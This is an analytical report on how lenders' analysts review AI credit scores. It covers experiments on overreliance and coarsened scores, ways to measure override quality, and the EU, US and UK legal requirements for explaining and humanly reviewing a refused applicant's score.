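Evidence from professional lenders on judging an application before seeing the AI's score is less encouraging. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) reports an experiment with 149 US loan specialists, who saw the AI's score before the application in a random tenth of cases and after it in the rest. The experiment also varied whether they had to estimate the chance of repayment before seeing the second piece of information. Neither the order nor the required estimate systematically affected their decisions.

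This is weak evidence against deciding first, because only about 600 of the 5,960 AI-assisted decisions fell into each of the smaller groups, and because writing down a percentage commits a person less than making a decision does. Still, a lender would be unwise to count on a first judgement to prevent overreliance, though it is more certain to be useful as a record.

### Showing less of the score

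Dreyfuss and Hoong ran an experiment mainly to test whether specialists decide better with a less detailed score. The specialists had an average of 12 years' experience. After ten practice cases, each approved or refused 50 real applications to Home Credit, an international lender whose records show who repaid on time. They saw each applicant's income, age, time in the job, loan size and three outside credit scores, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision.

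The AI's score was the estimated chance of repayment, so a higher score was better. Every specialist worked under five conditions. One had no AI, one showed the AI's exact score, and the other three showed only whether the score was above or below a single threshold, which was 30, 50 or 70.

| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Exact score | 69.8% |
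| Above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% |

Following the AI would have been right 82% of the time, compared with 66% for approving everyone. The exact score didn't help significantly compared with no AI. The message about 50 did better than every other condition, and specialists took about 43 seconds per application with it, about 7% less than with the exact score.

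Less information can help because the specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. The AI had already used the same facts, so their reading added nothing to its score. Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying and a specialist has a bad impression of the file. The specialist may treat 55% as weak support and refuse. The specialist is more likely to approve if told only that the chance is above 50%, because that could also mean 80% or 95%. For an applicant at 95%, this message is weaker support than the exact score, but few specialists would refuse that applicant anyway.

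The threshold has to match the decision. A threshold of 50 was right in this study because the researchers paid the same for a correct approval and a correct refusal. Messages about thresholds of 30 and 70 led to decisions no better than those made without AI. A lender that refuses applicants with more than a 20% chance of default would need a threshold of 80 on this scale.

Some specialists were also reluctant to use the tool. When they could choose, 69 wanted the exact score, 45 wanted a simple message and 35 wanted no AI. Those who chose the message were willing to give up an average of 3.8 cents of their 10-cent bonus to get it.

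This experiment shows how to make people follow advice that is better than their own judgement, not how to help them catch errors. The specialists had no documents or telephone and could have done no better than to obey the AI every time, unlike an analyst who knows about a maintenance contract. A simple message would also make the electrician at 24% and the warehouse worker at 55% look the same, although much weaker evidence would be enough to approve her. A lender could show the simple message first and reveal the exact score once the analyst has given a reason for a challenge.

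### When the model is usually right

The more accurate a model is, the less often a check finds an error. In the earlier example, correcting an error was worth 30 and a check cost 5, so checking was worthwhile only if the chance of finding an error was more than one in six. If a model makes a detectable error in 25 of every 100 files, the analyst should check them all. With a better model that makes only 10 such errors, the analyst should check none, and all 10 go uncorrected. If the checks would have caught every error, the better model therefore leads to more wrong decisions.

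Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, develops this argument mathematically and tests it with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and judged whether the candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so the right answers were known. The recruiters worked alone on the first four applications, practised on the next eight with their assigned AI and feedback, and then judged the 32 that counted. Dell'Acqua told them how accurate their AI was.

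The table gives results for the last 32 applications, adjusted for differences between recruiters. It leaves out 19 people who failed an attention check.

| AI's accuracy | Followed its advice | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Always right | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent much longer on each application than those with the better one. That is good evidence that people pay less attention when they expect the advice to be right. But the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they clicked to open parts of an application.

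The evidence for the paper's more striking claim, that people decide better with a worse AI, is much weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference was larger on a second measure, which also counted recruiters' confidence, but it was only borderline statistically significant. Most of the benefit of the worse AI came from experienced recruiters, who were more inclined to think for themselves, though this hurt their performance when the AI was always right.

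Inattention also can't be the whole problem. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have matched its accuracy if they had accepted all its advice, but they were right only 74% of the time. They must have rejected a lot of good advice as well as accepting some bad advice.

These results don't give a lender a reason to buy a worse model. In the example above, checking 100 files from the weaker model costs 500, while the 10 errors missed with the better model cost 300, so checking less is the right choice. Checking less becomes a problem when errors cost the lender more than they cost the analyst, or when the applicant bears the cost. In those cases, the lender can direct analysts to the files with suspicious entries.

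### Looking competent

Analysts may also reject good advice to protect their reputations. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a theoretical model to identify when this makes an unexplained recommendation better than an explained one.

They distinguish two reasons for a disagreement. The AI may have noticed something the person missed, or both may have seen the same facts and judged them differently. An analyst who missed a line in a bank statement can correct the mistake with little embarrassment, but changing a judgement about what the facts mean is closer to admitting that the AI is better at the job.

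Suppose an analyst wants to approve an applicant and the system recommends refusal. The analyst thinks the system has an 80% chance of being right if it found something new, but only 40% if it weighs the same facts differently. An explanation lets the analyst tell which reason applies and follow the recommendation only if the system found something new. If there is no explanation and both reasons are equally likely, the chance that the system is right is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%, so the analyst always follows the recommendation.

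Advice can be more persuasive without improving decisions. Li and colleagues show that when analysts care only about being right, hiding the AI's reasons generally makes their decisions worse, because they lose useful information. This can happen even when the analyst and the AI agree. Both might favour approval, for example, but the explanation might mention a recent string of credit applications that the analyst had overlooked and would give more weight than the model does.

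The result can reverse if analysts care about looking skilled. In the theory, skilled analysts trust their own judgement when they can see that the AI has no new facts. Less skilled analysts do the same to avoid looking weak, even though the AI's judgement is better than theirs. When nobody can see the AI's reasons, the skilled analysts follow it too, so the others can do so without looking weak. Hiding the reasons therefore improves overall accuracy if enough analysts are less skilled.

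The theory doesn't fit the false entries in this report well, because it assumes that the AI may miss a warning sign but never flags one that isn't there. The warehouse worker's missed payments were a false sign of this kind. Li and colleagues find that small numbers of false signs make no difference, but if they are the only kind of error, hiding the reasons makes the advice less persuasive. They also warn that the gain in accuracy may disappear where employers audit decisions or require documentation, as lenders often do.

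They suggest that systems could flag particular facts instead of presenting a full rival argument, and that people could consult the AI in private. The first suggestion suits credit well, because a flag such as "No credit limit on file" gives the analyst something to check without implying anything about the analyst's judgement. Private consultation would conflict with keeping a record of what the analyst saw before deciding.

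### What override records can show

When recording an override, the analyst usually picks a reason from a list, such as "income verified by new document" or "undisclosed debt". The lender can then count the reasons and compare analysts. A list is quick to use, but the lender learns little if half the entries are "other", so it helps to also require a sentence of explanation and a supporting document. The lender needs to count data corrections separately from overrides, because otherwise an analyst who fixes many false entries will look like someone who often ignores the model.

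Comparing analysts' override rates is fair only if they receive similar files. An analyst who handles self-employed applicants may have good reasons to override more often. Rates also vary by chance, so an analyst whose true override rate is 5% could easily have anywhere from one to ten overrides in a batch of 100 files.

The override rate also doesn't show how good the overrides were. The table gives four invented cases, each with 1,000 files. An error here means a problem, such as false data or a misapplied policy, that a full check of the documents would confirm.

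| Model's errors | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| 50 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 66 |
| 150 | 150 | 130 | 20 | 40 |
| 150 | 150 | 20 | 130 | 260 |

At each override rate, 2% and 15%, one analyst removes errors and the other adds them. A low rate could mean that the model is good, that analysts aren't paying attention, or that overriding takes too much paperwork. A high rate could mean that the model is poor or that analysts are overconfident.

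Some lenders limit the number of overrides. A strict limit can stop careless analysts from ignoring the model, but it can also stop a careful analyst from correcting an error after the month's allowance has run out. Using the limit to trigger a review avoids this problem.

The later performance of the loans is more informative, at least for applicants whom analysts approved against the model's advice. Suppose analysts approve 200 of these applicants, with an average predicted default rate of 26%, and 46 default. That is 23%, so the analysts chose slightly better than the model predicted. But if the lender gains 100 on each repaid loan and loses 400 on each default, it earns 15,400 and loses 18,400, so the overrides cost it 3,000. If only 30 had defaulted, it would have made 5,000.

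Even the second result wouldn't prove that the analysts had chosen well. The model might overestimate the risk of everyone who scores near 26%, and then the lender would have done just as well by approving 200 of them at random. Analysts may also have granted smaller loans, which are easier to repay. And when analysts refuse someone the model would approve, the lender usually has no repayment record to check the decision against.

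A lender has to look at files where analysts agreed with the model to find out how many errors they miss. It can have someone recheck a random sample of these files against the documents. It can also insert test files with known errors, such as a debt that belongs to someone else, and count how many the analysts catch. An analyst who finds 15 of 20 has a catch rate of 75%, but with so few tests the true rate could be between about 50% and 90%. The lender should also include test files without errors, because an analyst who challenged every file would catch all 20.

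## What does the law require when a score is challenged?

A lender that takes none of the steps just described may still be acting lawfully, depending on where it lends. The law may cover both what a refused applicant can demand, such as reasons, a correction or a review by a person, and what the lender must ensure about the analyst who carries out that review. A lender can meet one set of requirements without meeting the other. An applicant may have a right to a review even if no rule sets out what the reviewer has to know or do. Bank supervisors may also expect experts to scrutinise a model without giving applicants any rights.

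As of December 2026, a consumer who is refused credit can generally demand more in the EU than in the US. The EU also has detailed rules for human reviewers of credit scores, but they don't apply yet.

### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them just as seriously. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The article describes a right not to be subject to such decisions, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats it as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

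There are three exceptions. A company may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In each case, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" seems to give lenders an easy way to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends. The leading case on how much a lender can rely on a score is the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal which items it had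 used and how much each counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, the bureau would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally would not have the information to explain it.

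Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the ruling as covering banks whose employees take part in decisions but follow the score almost every time. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on the German court's factual finding about how lenders used the score. A bank that often departs from a bureau's score could therefore argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it.

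The court set no percentage for "almost all". In the first example of override rates, the lender refused 95% of the applicants who failed the cut-off, which might well count as almost all. The overall override rate, 2.9% in that example, is the wrong figure because the court was concerned with what happens to people with low scores.

But like an override rate, the 95% figure doesn't show how carefully the analysts worked. It is unclear whether the ruling would still cover a bureau's score if analysts reviewed it carefully and nearly always agreed with it.

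The ruling also applies less directly to a lender that builds its own model. In that case, there is no second company that could avoid giving an explanation, and the main question is whether the lender's own decision was solely automated, which depends on what the analyst did.

### What the applicant can find out

A person subject to an automated decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The CJEU explained what this means in its 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of the company's assessment. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford the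 contract.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman challenging her score needed the data about her, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. In the expert's view, the company would also have had to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

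The CJEU instead held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Sending a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough. The company also couldn't use the complexity of its method as an excuse. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

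Such an explanation could lead the warehouse worker to the false entry if the lender tells him that he would have passed with no missed payments. But the lender could instead tell him that he would have passed with 90 months in his job, which is equally true of the model and wouldn't lead him to the error.

An applicant who challenges a score should ask for the data as well as the explanation. The court noted that Article 15 separately gives people access to their personal data so they can check it, and Article 16 gives them a right to have inaccurate data corrected. These rights are more useful than an explanation for dealing with false entries, but they help less when the model never had a relevant fact.

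The court also limited the use of trade secrets as a defence. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The court found an Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access when that would reveal a trade secret.

The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for automated decisions. If a lender's analysts genuinely assess an application before refusing it, the lender may therefore owe the applicant less explanation under Article 15 than if it had refused automatically. For most consumer loans, a newer directive removes this difference.

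### A right to review for consumers

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. The final text published by the Council of the European Union doesn't require the assessment to be solely automated, so the right covers a consumer whose score falls in the band for manual review, even if an analyst makes the decision.

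The consumer can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. They can also give the lender their view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must promptly tell the consumer that it used automated processing, that they have a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision.

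The duty to explain falls on the lender, even if the score came from a bureau. A lender that buys scores needs enough information from the bureau to explain them. Otherwise its analysts will have a score that decides the case but no information about how the bureau calculated it, which is the situation that worried the CJEU.

The directive also requires a lender that refuses someone because of a database search to tell them the result, which database it searched and which categories of data it used. Consumers must receive notice within 30 days when a database registers arrears against them, and they must have a procedure for challenging the data it holds. That notice might have alerted the warehouse worker before he applied, but a bureau that had confused him with someone else could have sent it to the wrong person.

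Even after a review, the lender may lend only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet the obligations in the agreement. This limits low-side overrides, which a lender could otherwise treat as purely commercial decisions. The directive doesn't give a probability for "likely", but an analyst could more easily defend approving someone at 24% with a signed work contract than approving the warehouse worker at 55% with nothing new on file. If the analyst first corrects the record of his missed payments, the worker passes without an override.

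Article 18 of the directive requires the lender to assess the consumer using relevant and accurate information, verify that information appropriately and keep a record of it. An analyst who ignores a consumer's evidence that an entry is false will struggle to meet that standard. The article doesn't set a deadline for the review, require someone other than the first decision-maker to carry it out, or list the evidence the reviewer must examine.

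The directive excludes mortgages and loans of more than €100,000. It also protects only consumers, so the electrician isn't covered if she borrows for her business. She still has rights under the GDPR because the score uses her personal data, but a limited company generally has no rights under either law.

### The same directive in different countries

Consumers depend on their own country's law for these rights, because a directive doesn't directly impose duties on a private lender. EU countries had to apply the new rules from 20 November 2026, but many were late in passing them. In January 2026, the European Commission gave over 20 countries two months to report the laws they had passed, according to MLex's *EU tells more than 20 countries to apply consumer finance laws* (2026). That figure also includes countries that were late with separate rules on financial services sold at a distance.

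Several countries had new laws in place by the November date. Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026) reports that Ireland's regulations applied on time, and Bernitsas' *Greece’s New Consumer Credit Framework Is Now In Force* (2026) reports the same for Greece. France had issued its order in September 2025, according to Service Public's *Consumer credit* (2025). But the lower house of the Dutch parliament approved its bill only on 6 October 2026, and Loyens & Loeff's *Status CCD II* (2026) reported that the bill was still in the final stages at the end of that month.

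Germany's new law regulates scoring more strictly than the directive does. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026) explains that the creator of a score may not use a person's age, sex, name or address, or information about payments into and out of their bank accounts. The person can also find out the criteria and their weights, which is more than the CJEU required in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

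The article advises each lender to check how far these limits apply to its own scorecards. If the limits do apply, a German lender couldn't use bank transactions to build the kind of second model described earlier, which checks a score based on bureau data. An analyst could presumably still read a bank statement to verify someone's income, because the limits concern creating scores.

### What makes human involvement meaningful?

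The GDPR requires human intervention but doesn't define it. Europe's data protection authorities interpreted the requirement in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. According to these guidelines, Article 22 still covers a decision if a person routinely applies the automated result without any real influence on it. Human oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

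Even a careful analyst can fail this test. Suppose a lender lets its analysts approve applicants only up to a 30% probability of default, and the warehouse worker asks for a review. The analyst might examine his file for an hour and become convinced that the missed payments belong to someone else. But if the analyst can neither correct the data nor send the file to someone who can, the review cannot affect the result.

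An analyst who has full authority but sees only the score also fails, but because they have nothing to judge the decision by. The analyst must also be competent enough to recognise a suspicious entry and know which document would show whether it is correct.

But a review can be meaningful even if the decision doesn't change. Suppose the analyst obtains the warehouse worker's payment records, confirms that he missed both payments, considers his explanation and still refuses him credit. The worker has had a real review. A lender therefore shouldn't treat meeting a target for overturned decisions as proof of compliance, just as it shouldn't judge its analysts by their override rate.

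The EU's AI Act has more detailed requirements. It classifies AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, though very simple scorecards may fall outside its definition of an AI system. It places duties on both the developer of the system and the lender that uses it.

Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of the danger of relying on it too much. Under Article 26, the lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A lender would probably not meet this requirement if its analyst lacked the power to override a score or the time to look at the documents.

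Article 86 gives an applicant affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if the lender didn't automate the whole decision, as long as it used the system's output as a basis for it. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it could help the electrician if an analyst had genuinely reviewed the business loan application.

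Lenders don't yet have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, before the original start date of 2 August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The regulation postponed the requirements for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter of the Act from Articles 14 and 26, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules for classifying these systems. An applicant therefore can't safely rely on Article 86 before the new date.

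Some existing models may be exempt for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment also clarifies the Act's grace period. In general, a system already in use when the requirements start becomes subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. A lender that keeps an old model unchanged could therefore avoid the new oversight duties for some time, but its duties under the GDPR and national consumer credit law would still apply.

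Even when they apply, these articles won't guarantee that reviewers catch errors. Article 14 mentions overreliance but doesn't require lenders to measure it, for example with the test files described earlier. The experiments on explanations suggest that an analyst can understand a model better and still follow its wrong advice.

Germany already regulates pay, another influence on reviewers. Mittelstand Cafe reports that lenders may no longer tie the pay of staff who assess creditworthiness to the number or share of applications they approve. The Chinese lender studied by Chen and colleagues would have broken this rule even after it reformed its targets, because approvals still counted for half. German regulators also consulted on a rule about the knowledge these staff need, but had not issued a final version by mid-November 2026.

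### Reasons without a review in the United States

US federal law entitles most refused applicants to specific reasons for the refusal and lets them dispute errors in their credit reports, but it doesn't give them a general right to have a person review the score.

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must state the main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards.

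The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually used. A notice that cited the warehouse worker's income, which neither the model nor anyone else considered, would break the rule. But the lender doesn't have to explain how each factor lowered his score, and the regulation's official interpretation suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so reason codes fit the rule well.

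The official interpretation covers the kind of review band described at the start of this report. If the score alone leads to a refusal, the reasons given must come from the scoring system. If the score falls in a band where an analyst decides, and the analyst refuses, the reasons must come from both the score and the analyst's assessment. For example, an analyst who refuses the electrician partly because her largest customer has gone bankrupt can't send her a notice that mentions only her card use.

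An analyst who only confirms the score has made no separate assessment, so the only reasons the lender can honestly give are the model's. Regulation B doesn't make such a review unlawful, but the adverse action notice would show that the review had added nothing.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, had also published two circulars on how the duty to give reasons applies to complex models. Circular 2022-03 stated that a lender couldn't avoid giving specific reasons because its model was too complicated to explain. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders not to choose a reason from a standard form if it didn't reflect the real one. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, but lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons.

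### Correcting a credit report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives the warehouse worker a better way to challenge the false entry. If the lender refused him because of a credit report, it must name the bureau and tell him he can get a free copy and dispute errors. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete information that is inaccurate or that it can't verify. He can also ask the bureau to send the correction to lenders that received his report in the past six months.

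This corrects the data at the source, so the error shouldn't reappear when he applies elsewhere. But the Act doesn't require the lender to reconsider his application, so he may have to apply again to learn that he would pass with the missed payments removed.

The right to dispute a report also doesn't cover every ground for a challenge. The electrician could use it if the bureau had recorded the wrong card limit, but not to add her maintenance contract or show that the lender had used the wrong cut-off. Regulation B's duty to give reasons covers more borrowers than the EU's consumer directive because it also applies to business credit, though the rules are somewhat different for larger firms.

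### Unequal effects after April 2026

An applicant who suspects discrimination now has a narrower claim under Regulation B. In April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule removing the effects test, under which a neutral-looking lending policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and the lender could not justify it.

The earlier model penalised part-time work, which was more common among women than men. Under the effects test, the higher average risk it assigned to women could have been the start of a case against the lender, but under the revised regulation this difference isn't enough by itself. A lender still can't treat women worse because of their sex, whether openly or by deliberately using part-time work as a stand-in for sex. Other federal and state laws may also allow claims about unequal effects.

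An analyst would struggle to prove a deliberate choice from individual files. Comparing many applicants reveals the difference and still helps improve the model, but the comparison now carries less legal weight.

### Supervisors' expectations for models

US supervisors' expectations for people who challenge models apply more to model experts than to analysts reviewing individual applicants. The Federal Reserve and two other bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance in April 2026, and the new guidance calls for "effective challenge" by model validators.

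The guidance gives ordinary users a smaller role. It notes that their feedback can improve a model, and that managers may question the model's methods when they see unexpected results. It also treats a sound model as risky if people misuse it. An analyst who reports that the model repeatedly treats missing credit limits as high card use is giving the kind of feedback the guidance describes. But the guidance doesn't give the analyst authority over a score or require anyone to reply.

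It has nothing specific on overrides of individual credit decisions, but it does mention "overlays", which are adjustments to a model's output. For example, a bank might add two percentage points to every estimate because defaults have been rising. That changes many people's scores at once, whereas an override concerns one applicant. Lenders still have to look elsewhere for guidance on override rates, such as in the FDIC's card-lending manual.

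The guidance also gives explainability a modest role. It lists "interpretability measures" as one way to assess whether a model's design is sound, alongside comparison with other models, and notes that evaluating the theory behind a model may be less practical in some cases. It doesn't require a bank to explain each score to its analyst. It says users should understand a model's limits, even if the bank bought the model from a vendor that won't reveal its code.

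The definition of a model leaves another gap because it excludes fixed rules that don't rely on statistical, economic or financial theory. A model that estimates a 24% risk is covered, but a separate policy to refuse anyone with a recent debt collection account might not be. An analyst could therefore find a fault in the policy that the bank's model validators don't regard as their responsibility.

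The guidance isn't binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for failing to follow it, although they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, such as the language models that write credit memoranda, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence. If a bank uses a conventional model for the score and a language model for the rationale, the guidance may cover only the scoring model. The supervisors still expect banks to decide on suitable controls for the excluded systems.

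In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. According to the notice, the supervisors planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the kinds of AI the new guidance excludes.

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

UK law now defines a "solely automated" decision, a term the GDPR leaves undefined. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, with the new rules taking effect in February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes credit scoring.

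The Act also made it easier for lenders to use automated decisions, which generally no longer have to fit one of the three exceptions in the EU's version. Strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A lender that makes an automated decision must give the applicant information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

These safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. If an analyst took a meaningful part in refusing the electrician, the refusal wasn't solely automated, and the electrician can't use the safeguards to demand another review. She can still request her data, have errors corrected and complain to the lender. If the analyst only clicked to accept the score, the electrician keeps the safeguards.

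In its guidance on AI, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already said that reviewers should take an active part and have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should weigh and interpret the recommendation, looking at all the available input data and other relevant factors. A reviewer who only confirms that the model followed its own rules doesn't meet this standard.

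UK courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU made it after the UK left the EU. The UK government can make regulations specifying when human involvement is or isn't meaningful. For now, a lender has to judge this case by case, and what its analysts actually do matters more than whether its process includes a human approval step.

### One refusal, confirmed by an analyst

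Suppose the warehouse worker applies for a personal loan of 10,000 in the local currency in December 2026. The model gives him a 55% probability of default, and the lender refuses him automatically. He writes that he has never missed a payment and asks for a review. An analyst opens the file, sees the score and the reason "recent missed payments", and clicks "confirm" after 40 seconds without reading his letter or looking at any other records.

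The table shows how the rules apply to him in an EU country that has implemented the consumer directive, in the US and in the UK.

| Place | What he can demand | What the lender must ensure about the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| EU | An explanation, access to his data and its correction, a chance to give his view, and a review of the assessment and decision | The analyst must be able to change the result and must consider the relevant evidence; the AI Act's duties on training and support don't apply yet |
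| US | Accurate reasons and an investigation by the credit bureau, but no general right to human review | No general federal duty to provide a reviewer or make the review meaningful |
| UK | Information about the decision, access to his data and its correction, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result | The analyst must take an active part and have the authority and competence to change the result |

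In the EU, the lender has probably failed to provide a proper review, because nobody considered the specific reason the warehouse worker gave for doubting the data. The lender could correctly argue that the directive doesn't prescribe a method of review and that a review need not end in approval, but that wouldn't explain how it verified the disputed information. Courts have had little time to interpret the new right, so the exact standard is still uncertain.

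Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, a decision is just as automated when a person only passes on the model's result. Having the analyst click before the refusal instead of after it therefore wouldn't solve the lender's problem. The lender would still need an exception to the ban and owe the applicant the safeguards.

In the UK, too, a 40-second confirmation is unlikely to count as meaningful human intervention. The first refusal was automated, so the applicant was entitled to that intervention and to a way to contest the decision. The analyst's failure to read his letter is a more serious problem than the speed, because an experienced analyst can sometimes settle a simple question quickly.

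In the US, the lender may have done nothing wrong. The notice is accurate in the sense that Regulation B requires because "recent missed payments" is the factor the model used, even though the applicant didn't miss any. His remedy is to dispute the entry with the credit bureau. If the bureau corrects it, he can ask the lender to run the model again, but the lender can tell him to submit a new application instead.

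The outcome in Europe could depend on what the lender recorded, because the GDPR requires a company to be able to show that it handles personal data lawfully and accurately. A log showing that the analyst opened only the score would support the warehouse worker's complaint. The lender would have a stronger case, even if the refusal stood, if the log showed that the analyst had read the worker's letter, compared the account numbers and obtained the payment records.
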